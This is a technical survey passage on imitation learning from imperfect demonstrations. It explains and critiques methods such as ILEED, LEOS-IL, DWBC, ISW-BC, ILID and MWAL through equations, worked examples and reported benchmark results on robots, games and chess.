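Beliaev and colleagues proved that the true policy always minimises ILEED's loss, but acknowledge that other policies may too. They also proved that the answer is unique under conditions that include knowing the state descriptions $f(s)$. The uniqueness proof relies on states that share skills. For example, a driver's task at a junction might combine braking and turning, so that its description is the sum of the descriptions of braking and turning. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.5 at both skills then has an expertise of 0.5 at the junction, and one with 0.3 at both has 0.16.

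Suppose the learner mistakenly adopts policies for braking and turning that are each 80% the true policy and 20% random choice. To fit the data, it has to raise the two demonstrators' levels to 0.625 and 0.375, which makes their levels at the junction 0.74 and 0.26. To match the first demonstrator's recorded moves there, the learner's junction policy would have to be 68% the true one, but to match the second's it would have to be 59%. No single policy can do both, so the data rule out this mistake.

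This argument fails when each demonstrator has one expertise level for all states. The learner can then make the policy more random by the same amount in every state and raise all the expertise levels to compensate, as long as no level has to exceed 1. Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single level in three of their four main experiments because varying the level between states did not improve performance.

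### ILEED in tests

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and improved the final reward by 7% on average and by as much as 60%. The settings range from small simulated games to recorded human demonstrations, and some support the error model more strongly than others.

In the simulated games, the demonstrators made exactly the errors that ILEED assumes, mixing a trained policy with random moves. In a game about avoiding obstacles, one of ten demonstrators followed the trained policy 99% of the time and the other nine only 1% of the time. ILEED scored 0.91, close to the trained policy's 0.95, while behavioural cloning scored 0.18 and GAIL scored −0.82. When all ten followed the trained policy 99% of the time, ILEED still scored 0.94 to behavioural cloning's 0.63, so its advantage did not depend only on finding the good demonstrator. But in a game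 where the player has to unlock a door, GAIL beat ILEED by 0.96 to 0.57 when one demonstrator was good.

Beliaev and colleagues ran ILEED and behavioural cloning 20 times each on every game and kept the run that best fitted the demonstrations. This choice did not require the true reward, so a user with only demonstrations could make it too.

The robot data came from six people who controlled a simulated arm in RoboMimic's nut task. The strongest competing method was BC-RNN, a form of behavioural cloning that uses information from earlier steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

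| Demonstrators | BC-RNN | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Two average | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Two better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and average | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Average and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

ILEED's gains were largest for pairs of people with the same grade and disappeared for the full group of six. If the gains came from telling skilled people from unskilled ones, they should have been largest when the group was most mixed. People with the same grade may still differ in skill, and three runs leave room for chance, but these results are poor evidence that estimating expertise caused the gains.

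The chess data test the expertise estimates more directly. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from Lichess and grouped the players into five bands by rating, but did not give ILEED the bands' ratings. Its expertise estimates, from the weakest band to the strongest, were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is correct, although the top two bands are almost tied. The learned policy was very weak. By a chess program's evaluation, it lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for behavioural cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

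The fourth experiment, which joined three games into one task, provides the clearest evidence for recording who gave each demonstration. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one game and followed a good policy only 1% of the time in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 and behavioural cloning 0.10, but ILEED scored 0.70 by combining the demonstrators' strengths. ILEED's score fell to 0.10 when Beliaev and colleagues removed the demonstrators' identities, and to 0.19 when they gave each demonstrator a single expertise level for all states. When all three demonstrators were good at all three games, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94.

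### People who pursue the wrong goal

Uniform noise cannot describe a misconception. A person who believes that a dangerous road is the quickest one will choose it consistently. Beliaev and Pedarsani criticise ILEED for treating every demonstrator as a noisy copy of an expert, and their method, IRLEED, allows for mistaken goals as well. The true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, and demonstrator *i* acts on the weights $\theta+\epsilon_i$ with precision $\beta_i$:

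$$\pi_i(a|s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

The term $\epsilon_i$ is the person's bias, and the value $Q$ accounts for the person's later randomness. Training adjusts θ so that the model's behaviour matches the demonstrators', with more weight on precise demonstrators.

The added flexibility makes θ harder to identify. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is one of the best-fitting answers, but note that it may not be the only one. Behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$, so for any θ there are biases that reproduce each demonstrator's behaviour exactly. The likelihood alone therefore cannot distinguish one θ from another.

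The result then depends on how training proceeds. If training starts with all biases at zero and uses the same step size throughout, every update changes θ by the sum of the changes to the individual biases. θ therefore tends to capture whatever the demonstrators have in common. This works if their biases cancel out, but a bias they all share, such as believing that the dangerous road is the quickest, will end up in θ.

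### LEOS-IL: predicting who did it

LEOS-IL, which Pan, Lu and colleagues present in *Imitating the Imperfect*, accepts errors of any form as long as all the demonstrators draw on the same ones. Each demonstrator's data are a mixture of two behaviours,

$$\rho_i=\alpha_i\,\rho_E+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_N,$$

where $\rho_E$ is the optimal policy's occupancy measure and $\rho_N$ is that of one unknown worse policy. The expertise level $\alpha_i$ is the share of demonstrator *i*'s state-action pairs that came from the optimal policy. The levels must differ between demonstrators, but nobody has to supply them.

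The learner has no labels for good and bad, but it does know who produced each pair. If skilled people produce a certain pair far more often than unskilled people do, the pair is probably good. LEOS-IL trains a network to give every pair a confidence score *c*, converts the score into a prediction of who produced the pair, and corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. The probability that demonstrator *i* produced a pair with score *c* is

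$$T_i(c)=\frac{\mu_i(\alpha_i-\alpha')\,c+\mu_i\,\alpha'(1-\alpha_i)}{\sum_j\big[\mu_j(\alpha_j-\alpha')\,c+\mu_j\,\alpha'(1-\alpha_j)\big]}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the demonstrator's share of the data, and α′ is the share of good pairs in the setting where the learner will use the scores. Pan and colleagues fix α′ at one half. The numerator is then proportional to $\mu_i[\alpha_i c+(1-\alpha_i)(1-c)]$, the demonstrator's share of the data times the chance that the demonstrator would produce a pair of that quality.

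For example, if two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data and have levels of 0.9 and 0.1, a pair that is certainly good came from the first with probability 0.9, and one that is certainly bad with probability 0.1. If 74% of the occurrences of a particular pair came from the first demonstrator, the pair's score must be 0.8, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If both demonstrators had the same level, the predicted share would be one half whatever the score, so knowing who supplied a pair would not help to determine its score.

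The formula needs the expertise levels, so LEOS-IL estimates them and the scores in turn:

1. Give each demonstrator a random level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the scoring network so that the converted scores predict who produced each pair.
3. Set each demonstrator's level to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. If the final levels are almost identical, with a variance below 0.0005, start again from new random levels.
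5. Ask an expert about a few pairs, and reverse all the scores and levels if most of the answers contradict them.

The restart rule guards against runs in which the network becomes overconfident and stops distinguishing the demonstrators. But it assumes that the demonstrators differ by at least a minimum amount. Six levels spaced evenly from 0.08 to 0.12 have a variance of about 0.0002, so the rule would reject the correct answer every time.

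### Anchor points and inversion

The mixture model also has an identifiability gap, because many explanations fit the frequencies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 if the worse policy can be anything. The optimal policy may always choose A and the worse one always B, with levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The worse policy may instead choose at random, which gives ILEED's levels of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Or the optimal policy may choose A 90% of the time and the worse one 60% of the time, with levels of 1, 0.33 and 0.

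Pan and colleagues close this gap by assuming that the data contain anchor points, some pairs that almost certainly came from the optimal policy and others that almost certainly came from the worse one. In the example, A must belong entirely to one policy and B to the other, which leaves only the first explanation and its inversion. The assumption is reasonable when experts reach states that novices never reach and novices get into trouble that experts avoid. It is doubtful when all demonstrators make the same movements and differ only in how often they make each one.

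The expert's answers correct the inversion. If A is the tempting shortcut that damages the equipment, LEOS-IL may first assign levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, as though A were right. One correct answer from the expert about A then changes them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. ILEED cannot correct this error, because it assumes that mistakes are spread evenly and therefore that the most common action is right.

Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main tests and found that a single query worked about as well. In their easier test, the scores classified more than 99% of pairs correctly, so a single answer was very unlikely to mislead. In the harder test, accuracy on the simulated Ant robot was about 90% before any correction. A single query about a randomly chosen pair would then give the wrong verdict about one time in ten, while a majority of five would be wrong less than one time in a hundred.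 The queries provide very little oracle supervision, but without them the method can only sort the data into two unlabeled groups.

Those groups might not differ in quality. Suppose three demonstrators usually lift a bin into place, three usually slide it, and both methods work. The mixture model fits this well, with one style as the optimal policy and the other as the worse one. The expert's answers would then determine which good technique the learner treats as a mistake, unless the expert could answer that neither was wrong.

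### How accurate the expertise levels are

The tests suited the model closely. Pan and colleagues trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, saved an early policy and the final one, and mixed data from the two in different proportions to create six demonstrators. All six therefore shared the same kind of bad behaviour. The mixing proportions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other.

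| Demonstrator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level, spread | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.900 |
| Estimate, Hopper (least accurate) | 0.101 | 0.259 | 0.418 | 0.575 | 0.734 | 0.892 |
| True level, bunched | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Estimate, Swimmer (most accurate) | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Estimate, Walker2d (least accurate) | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.287 |

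When the demonstrators' levels were spread out, the average error was below 0.004 on all five robots. The first random start always passed the variance check on the four robots for which Pan and colleagues report the number of starts. When the levels were bunched together, the average error ranged from 0.028 to 0.134, and the method needed up to ten starts on average. It still ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all of them. On Walker2d, its estimate of the worst demonstrator's share of good pairs was more than three times the true share.

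The overestimates come from bad pairs that score above 0.5. On Ant, LEOS-IL misclassified about 2,900 of the 27,000 bad pairs as good. Since there were only 3,000 good pairs, this roughly doubled the apparent amount of good data.

LEOS-IL corrects most of these mistakes in a second stage, when it trains a policy using the scores as a reward. It keeps updating the scores, treats the learner's own behaviour as bad, and repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring share *k* of the demonstration data as good. On Ant with bunched levels, the proportion of pairs labelled good that were good rose from 52% to 98%.

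The correction relies on information from outside the data, however, because Pan and colleagues set *k* to the true proportion of good pairs, 0.5 in one test and 0.1 in the other. On Ant with bunched levels, raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the policy's return from 5,932 to 1,757, while lowering it to 0.05 made almost no difference. In that test, at least, guessing too low was safer than guessing too high, which matters to a user who doesn't know the proportion.

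The bunched test was also sensitive to α′. At 0.4, LEOS-IL labelled every pair on Ant as bad, and at 0.6 it classified only 20% of pairs correctly. With spread levels, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 gave more than 99% accuracy.

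## Relying on a small set of trusted demonstrations

LEOS-IL needs an expert's answers about a few state-action pairs to determine which of its two groups is the good one. A larger family of methods relies instead on complete demonstrations that someone vouches for. The learner gets a small trusted set and a much larger set of unknown quality, and it trains offline, without acting in the environment. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving company that has some recordings of experienced drivers and far more of ordinary ones. The code for *Discriminator Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* includes a test with only one trusted demonstration, where the larger set contains 200 expert demonstrations mixed with 2,000 from a random policy.

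Trusted demonstrations prevent a method from mistaking bad behaviour for good. If three demonstrators mostly take a tempting shortcut, A, one trusted demonstration that takes B in the same state shows that A is the mistake. Methods that use trusted demonstrations can also work when good behaviour is a small minority of the data.

### Whether trusted demonstrations are labels

One view is that this setting avoids an oracle, because nobody scores or compares the demonstrations in the large dataset, and the collector may already know who the experienced drivers were. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) calls the setting practical because suboptimal policies can supply the extra data cheaply.

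The opposing view is that vouching for a demonstration is a way of labelling it, because the judgement of quality comes from outside the data. Trusting a demonstration of 1,000 steps amounts to giving each of its 1,000 state-action pairs a confidence score of 1. 2IWIL also relies on outside judgement, but it needs graded scores for a sample of good and bad pairs.

These methods do not meet the "no labels" condition, because the learner is given demonstrations marked as trusted. But the labels take much less work to produce, because one judgement covers a whole demonstration and nobody has to grade the bad ones. The learner then has to infer which of the remaining data resemble the expert's.

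### Turning a discriminator into weights

Let $\rho_E$ be the expert's occupancy measure and $\rho_U$ the distribution of all the data, trusted and untrusted together. A discriminator $d(s,a)$ learns to give high values to trusted pairs and low values to pairs from the full dataset:

$$\max_d\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_E(s,a)\log d(s,a)+\rho_U(s,a)\log\big(1-d(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

For each pair, the derivative $\rho_E/d-\rho_U/(1-d)$ is zero when

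$$d=\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_U},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{1-d}=\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_U}.$$

Weighting every recorded pair by $d/(1-d)$ therefore turns the full dataset into the expert's distribution.

In the one-state example, the expert always goes left and 60% of all recorded moves go left. The discriminator gives left a value of 1/1.6, or 0.625, and a weight of 0.625/0.375, or about 1.67. Right gets a value and a weight of 0. These weights are the same as those from an oracle's confidence scores, but nobody had to supply the scores or α. If only 40% of the moves go left, the weight for left rises to 2.5 and the weight for right stays at 0.

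### DWBC and DemoDICE

DWBC, the method of *Discriminator Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, allows for the expert behaviour hidden in the untrusted data $\rho_b$. Like UID-GAIL it uses positive-unlabelled learning, but its known class is the trusted set. If η is the assumed share of expert behaviour in the untrusted data, the discriminator maximises

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log d]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_b}[\log(1-d)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log(1-d)].$$

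The last term cancels the expert's contribution to the middle term. With the correct η, the best discriminator is $d=\eta\rho_E/\rho_b$, which is the confidence score for an untrusted pair. Unlike the plain density ratio, this method requires choosing η.

DWBC then runs weighted behavioural cloning. As Yue and colleagues write them out, the weights are

$$\frac{1}{1-d}\ \text{ for untrusted pairs},\qquad b-\frac{\eta}{d(1-d)}\ \text{ for trusted pairs},$$

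where *b* is a constant that someone sets. The trusted pairs' weight includes *d* because DWBC trains the policy and the discriminator together, and the discriminator takes into account how likely the current policy is to choose each action.

DWBC weights each untrusted pair by $1+d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the discriminator's output, so the weight never falls below 1. Suppose there are nine bad pairs for every good one, and the discriminator gives the good pair 0.9 and each bad pair 0.1. The good pair then has a weight of 10, and so do the nine bad pairs combined. With weights of $d/(1-d)$, the totals would be 9 for the good pair and 1 for the bad pairs. DWBC therefore depends heavily on the trusted pairs' extra weight when good data are rare.

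DemoDICE, a method from 2022, chooses a policy by minimising two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_U).$$

The first term draws the learner towards the expert. The other keeps it close to behaviour that the data cover, since an offline learner cannot find out what happens elsewhere. Rearranging the objective gives

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_U}\Big]-(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_U),$$

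so the logarithm of the density ratio acts as a reward, and a discriminator can supply it.

The extra term biases the policy toward the behavior in the full dataset. Suppose in a single state the expert goes left 90% of the time and the full dataset is split evenly between left and right. With λ = 1, the best policy under this objective goes left only 75% of the time, however much data there is. With λ = 0.05, it goes left 89% of the time.

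### What importance weighting guarantees

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, Li, Xu and colleagues criticise both methods for this kind of bias. Their method, ISW-BC, uses $d/(1-d)$ itself as the weight in behavioural cloning and can drop pairs whose weight falls below a threshold.

They compare three upper bounds on how much return the learner loses relative to the expert. Let *S* be the number of states, *H* the length of an episode, $N_E$ the number of trusted demonstrations and $N_S$ the number of others. Cloning only the trusted set has a bound proportional to $SH^2/N_E$. Cloning all the data equally replaces $N_E$ with the total number of demonstrations, apart from a logarithmic factor, but adds a term that more data cannot remove: the untrusted share of the data times the gap in return between the expert and the other demonstrators. ISW-BC has no such term, and its bound is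 proportional to

$$\frac{SH^2}{N_E+N_S/\mu}.$$

Here μ is the largest ratio of how often the expert visits a state-action pair to how often the other demonstrators do. With 10 trusted demonstrations, 1,000 others and μ = 20, the denominator is 60, so the bound is one sixth of what it would be with the trusted set alone. If the expert visits a pair that the others never visit, μ is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

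The guarantee also depends on how the discriminator generalises. Li and colleagues proved that ISW-BC is identical to cloning the trusted set if the discriminator treats every pair as unrelated to the others. A good pair that appears only in the untrusted data then gets $d=0$ and a weight of 0, because no trusted demonstration contains it. ISW-BC can use such pairs only if the discriminator generalises to them from similar trusted pairs.

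Li and colleagues therefore assume that the discriminator's features allow a clean separation between expert-like pairs and all others. They don't say how to find such features, but report that neural networks usually learn suitable ones. Besides requiring a trusted set, the method assumes that behaviour resembling the expert's in those features is good.

The experiments used four simulated robots with one trusted demonstration each, and five Atari games with 50,000 trusted frames. The extra data were either recordings from throughout an agent's training ("replay") or expert data with some actions replaced by noise. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

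| Method | Robots, replay | Robots, noisy | Atari, replay | Atari, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the trusted set | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Cloning all data equally | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| DemoDICE | 94 | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| ISW-BC | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

The replay results are weak evidence about weighting, since cloning all the data did almost as well. The agents that produced the replay data had reached expert level early in training, so most of the data were good. The noisy data are a better test. ISW-BC had the highest average on them, although DWBC beat it on two of the four robots. But 11 of the 16 demonstrations for each robot were clean, counting the trusted one, so this test does not show what happens when good data are rare.

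### How large the trusted set has to be

If the discriminator works, the bound for ISW-BC depends only weakly on the number of trusted demonstrations. In the example above, going from 10 to 20 trusted demonstrations raises the denominator from 60 to 70, which lowers the bound by 14%. The same change halves the bound for cloning the trusted set alone.

However, a good discriminator is harder to train with a small trusted set. According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), a severe imbalance between the two datasets tends to bias the discriminator's boundary, which makes the weights unreliable. The paper proposes an extra term in the discriminator's training objective to counter this. With one trusted demonstration and 2,200 others of equal length, a classifier that rejected every pair would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Giving the two datasets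 equal total weight removes this advantage, but a large network can still memorise the trusted pairs and reject everything else, in which case ISW-BC would only clone the one demonstration.

The number of trusted demonstrations matters less than the range of situations they cover. Ten trusted drives along the same dry motorway provide little information about how to drive at an icy junction, and the discriminator may reject careful driving there because it differs from the trusted examples.

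### Good behaviour where the expert never went

Yue and colleagues mainly criticise DWBC and ISW-BC for discarding good behaviour in states the expert never visited, because both methods favour state-action pairs that resemble the trusted ones. In a simple four-room maze, Yue and colleagues supplied one expert demonstration from one starting point. A learner that starts elsewhere needs a route to the goal, which the untrusted data may contain.

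*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) raises a similar objection and suggests that weights should be based on the advantage, as WGAIL's ideal weights are. Such weights would keep good actions wherever they occur. The learner cannot compute the advantage, so the method trains a discriminator as a substitute.

Yue and colleagues' method, ILID, judges an action by where it leads:

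1. Train a discriminator on states alone, to recognise states that the expert visits.
2. Search the untrusted demonstrations for such states.
3. Go back up to *K* steps from each one and keep the actions that led there.
4. Clone these actions in unfamiliar states, and follow the expert in familiar ones.

If an ordinary driver skids onto the verge and steers back onto the road, ILID keeps the steering that brought the car back. It leaves out the action that caused the skid, because the expert's own action is available for the state just before the skid.

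The supporting theory assumes that each action always has the same effect and that the expert is optimal. It considers recorded moves that lead from a starting state straight to the beginning of an expert demonstration. With $n_E$ trusted demonstrations and $n_S$ such moves, the expected loss of return is at most

$$\frac{SH}{e\,(n_E+n_S)}+(\Delta+1)\sqrt{\frac{S}{e\,n_E}},$$

where *e* is Euler's number and Δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between starting states. With enough recovery moves the first term vanishes, and four times as many trusted demonstrations halve what remains. Yue and colleagues emphasise that the remaining term does not contain *H*, so errors no longer build up over the episode. This is a real gain only if all starting states are about equally good, since Δ can itself be as large as *H*.

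ILID was tested on 21 tasks, with 1,000 low-quality demonstrations for each. Six of the results are below, on the same scale from random (0) to expert (100).

| Task | Trusted demonstrations | Cloning them alone | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 16.7 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Ant | 1 | −15.6 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 64.6 |
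| Robot hand with a hammer | 10 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| Lifting an object, from images | 25 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |
| Placing a square nut, from images | 25 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 37.8 |

ILID was the best method on every task except Hopper. Its advantage was largest in the mazes, where the main difficulty is getting back to a known route. These results strongly support the objection, though each comes from only three training runs.

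Returning to the expert's states is not always good behaviour. ILID checks only where actions lead, so it gives credit to a driver who cuts across a pavement to rejoin the road. It also gives no credit to a sound alternative route until that route comes within *K* steps of a state the expert visited. Yue and colleagues claim only that returning to known states is better than acting at random.

### Reusing the good parts of bad demonstrations

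A flawed demonstration often contains good stretches. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient's medical record with sound treatment at most stages and a wrong dose at one. Its method, SDIL, divides behaviour into skills, which are distinct ways of choosing actions over a short period. A controller picks a skill based on the last few steps, and the skill determines the action.

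SDIL first learns skills from all the data, with a training term that pushes them to differ from each other. It then freezes the skills and retrains the controller on the trusted set to choose the skills an expert would use. Finally, it adjusts the whole system to imitate the trusted set and move away from the worst untrusted pairs.

To find those pairs, SDIL scores each skill by how much more often it appears in trusted data than in untrusted data:

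$$\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}-p_{\text{untrusted}}}{p_{\text{trusted}}}.$$

A skill that accounts for 30% of trusted steps and 10% of untrusted ones scores 0.67, while one that accounts for 5% and 20% scores −3. SDIL multiplies this score by how accurately the skill predicts actions, then rescales the result to between −1 and 1. The score has the weakness that Yue and colleagues criticise, because a skill for recovering from mistakes will be rare in a trusted set without mistakes.

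| Training | Four-room maze, reward | Door and key, reward | Medical treatment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, trusted data only | 27.6 | 83.4 | 43.7% |
| DWBC, all data | 28.3 | 87.1 | 45.1% |
| SDIL, trusted data only | 28.2 | 86.1 | 44.6% |
| SDIL, all data | 33.5 | 93.2 | 49.4% |

SDIL gained little from its structure alone and much more from the untrusted data, as it was designed to. The medical figures measure how often SDIL predicted the treatment in trusted records it had not seen, so they don't show whether patients would do better. Zhao and colleagues attribute DWBC's lower scores to its rating whole demonstrations, but the weights Yue and colleagues give for DWBC apply to single state-action pairs.

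### Repairing demonstrations with diffusion models

Other researchers try to correct the bad data themselves. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples, and after training it can turn noise into new examples of the same kind. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, train one only on the trusted demonstrations, treating each state-action pair as a single list of numbers. They then add noise to every untrusted pair *x*,

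$$\hat x=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and a smaller $\bar\alpha$ means more of it. The model removes the noise step by step, and ordinary behavioural cloning or GAIL runs on the result. The hope is that the added noise drowns the demonstrator's error, and that the model, which has seen only expert behaviour, restores the pair without it.

If too little noise is added, the error remains, but too much erases the original pair, and the model then produces imitations of the few trusted demonstrations. Because the model also rewrites the state, it may move a pair from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, which loses coverage that the untrusted data could have provided.

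Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between a repaired pair and the pair an expert would have produced. The limit is the size of the original error plus terms that grow with the added noise. Because it is never smaller than the original error, it does not guarantee that the repair reduces that error.

In experiments on four simulated robots with six kinds of poor data each, cloning the repaired data gave the highest return in 20 of 24 cases. With the noisiest demonstrations on Walker2d, it reached 1,697, compared with 1,039 for DWBC and 21 for cloning all the data unrepaired. Repair did harm when the data were already good. With the mildest noise on Hopper, it lowered the return from 3,090 to 1,825. The results for repaired data use the best amount of added noise for each dataset, which ranged from 1 to 100 steps, so they involve tuning against the true reward.

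Wang and colleagues ran a test with ten recordings of people using a robot arm to move a nut towards a peg. They used the true reward as the oracle, taking the two recordings with the highest reward as the trusted set. The repaired data gave a success rate of 86%, against 82% for DWBC and 76% for plain cloning. Each method had 50 trials, so the lead over DWBC was two successes.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (October 2025) uses outlier scores instead of a trusted set. It scores every state and every action, giving a high score to a value that lies in a sparser region than its neighbours, and labels the lower-scoring half of the states and of the actions "clean". It trains diffusion models only on pairs in which both the state and the action are clean. One model then repairs suspect actions using the state, and another repairs suspect states using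 the action. The method discards pairs in which both are suspect.

The "clean" data are therefore a guess based on the majority assumption. In a task where a robot arm picks up an object, with noise added independently to a fifth of the states and a fifth of the actions, the method raised the success rate from 44% to 91%. Success fell to 33% when the method treated only 40% of the values as clean, and to 3% when it treated only 30% as clean. Outlier scores work well for random noise because the noise scatters values into sparse regions. But a mistake that many demonstrators repeat forms a dense cluster, so the method would probably treat it as clean and train the diffusion models on it.

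### Borrowing confidence scores from another environment

Trusted data may exist for a similar task but not for the target task. For instance, demonstrations are easy to score in simulation. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, train a confidence predictor on scored demonstrations from a source environment and apply it to unscored ones from the target environment. The two environments may have different states and actions, for example when one robot arm has seven working joints and the other has five.

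The method assumes that some relation pairs source states with target states and that every action in one environment has a counterpart in the other, such that taking matching actions in paired states always leads to paired states again. Nobody has to supply this pairing.

A source encoder compresses source state-action pairs into a shared code, and a second network predicts confidence from the code. Cao and colleagues then freeze both networks and train a target encoder against discriminators, which are trained to identify the environment a code came from. The discriminators compare sequences of several steps as well as single pairs, because the order of events helps match pairs across environments. In making a burger, for example, the bottom bun comes before the filling. Other discriminators compare the predicted confidence scores. Finally, the learner imitates the target demonstrations,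 weighted by these scores.

With scores borrowed from a four-legged robot, a five-legged robot achieved a return of 1,556, compared with 508 for unweighted GAIL and 1,623 with the true scores. An arm with two joints disabled succeeded in 93% of attempts at one version of a reaching task, compared with 43% for GAIL and 100% with the true scores. In a harder version, where the two arms' states had less in common, it succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 21% for GAIL and 60% with the true scores. The method also outperformed the methods it was compared with when the scores came from a simulated arm and the demonstrations from a real one.

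Correspondence covers how states change but not how good they are. A simulated arm can graze a shelf without consequence, while a real arm making the same motion scratches it. The real motion would still get a high borrowed score. Matching the overall distribution of scores also works best when the two datasets contain similar shares of good and bad behaviour. When Cao and colleagues made the source data for the five-legged robot progressively less like the target data, the return fell from 1,525 to 1,346. They name strict correspondence as the method's main limitation and hope to replace it with a weaker condition on the confidence scores alone.

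## Using knowledge of the task instead of quality labels

A person who cannot say which demonstrations are good may still know a lot about the task. For example, they may know that collisions are bad, or that a T-shirt must be flat before it can be folded neatly. Such facts stay true even when every demonstrator makes the same mistake, which is when methods based on majorities, added noise or predictability most often fail. But someone has to choose the facts and express them in a form that a learner can use.

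### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use a simple kind of task knowledge. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. The weights are unknown, but each feature is defined so that more of it is better. The weights are therefore never negative, and they sum to 1.

Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects, and $\mu_E$ the demonstrator's totals. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng looks for a policy whose totals match $\mu_E$. As Syed and Schapire point out, such a policy is almost as good as the demonstrator but also almost as bad. They solve a different problem:

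$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_w\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The inner minimum is the learner's worst comparison with the demonstrator, which occurs when all the weight is on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest. So $v^*$ is the largest lead the learner can achieve on all features at once. It is never negative, and the learned policy's return is at least the demonstrator's return plus $v^*$, apart from estimation errors.

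Suppose the demonstrator collects 5 units of speed and 5 of safety, and another policy collects 7 and 6. That policy is better by between 1 and 2 units, whatever the weights. If nobody knows whether speed is good, Syed and Schapire advise including both speed and its negative as features. The same policy then trails by 2 on negative speed, and only a policy that matches the demonstrator's speed avoids falling behind. If every feature appears with its negative, $v^*$ is zero and the learner can only mimic the demonstrator. Knowing the signs therefore lets the learner surpass the demonstrator. This knowledge also prevents inversion, because the reversed reward would need negative weights.

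Their algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. Syed and Schapire tested it on a simulated three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

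| Demonstrator | Abbeel and Ng's method | MWAL |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions (1.1 per second) | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow, tries to hit cars and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions per second | Medium speed, no collisions |
| None | – | Medium speed, no collisions |

MWAL drove the same way after watching a driver who tried to crash as it did with no demonstrations, so that policy came from the features alone. Watching the fast driver made it drive worse. The reward might depend only on speed, so MWAL could be sure of matching that driver only by driving just as fast, and it then had a collision every two seconds.

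The scale of the features also matters, and choosing it meant making a judgement about quality without looking at a demonstration. The slowest driving scored ½ for speed, which was also the highest possible score for avoiding collisions. With no demonstrator, the worst-case weights could therefore always fall on collisions or leaving the road, so safety took priority over speed. Halving the speed scores could have made a few collisions worthwhile.

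### Doing better than each demonstration

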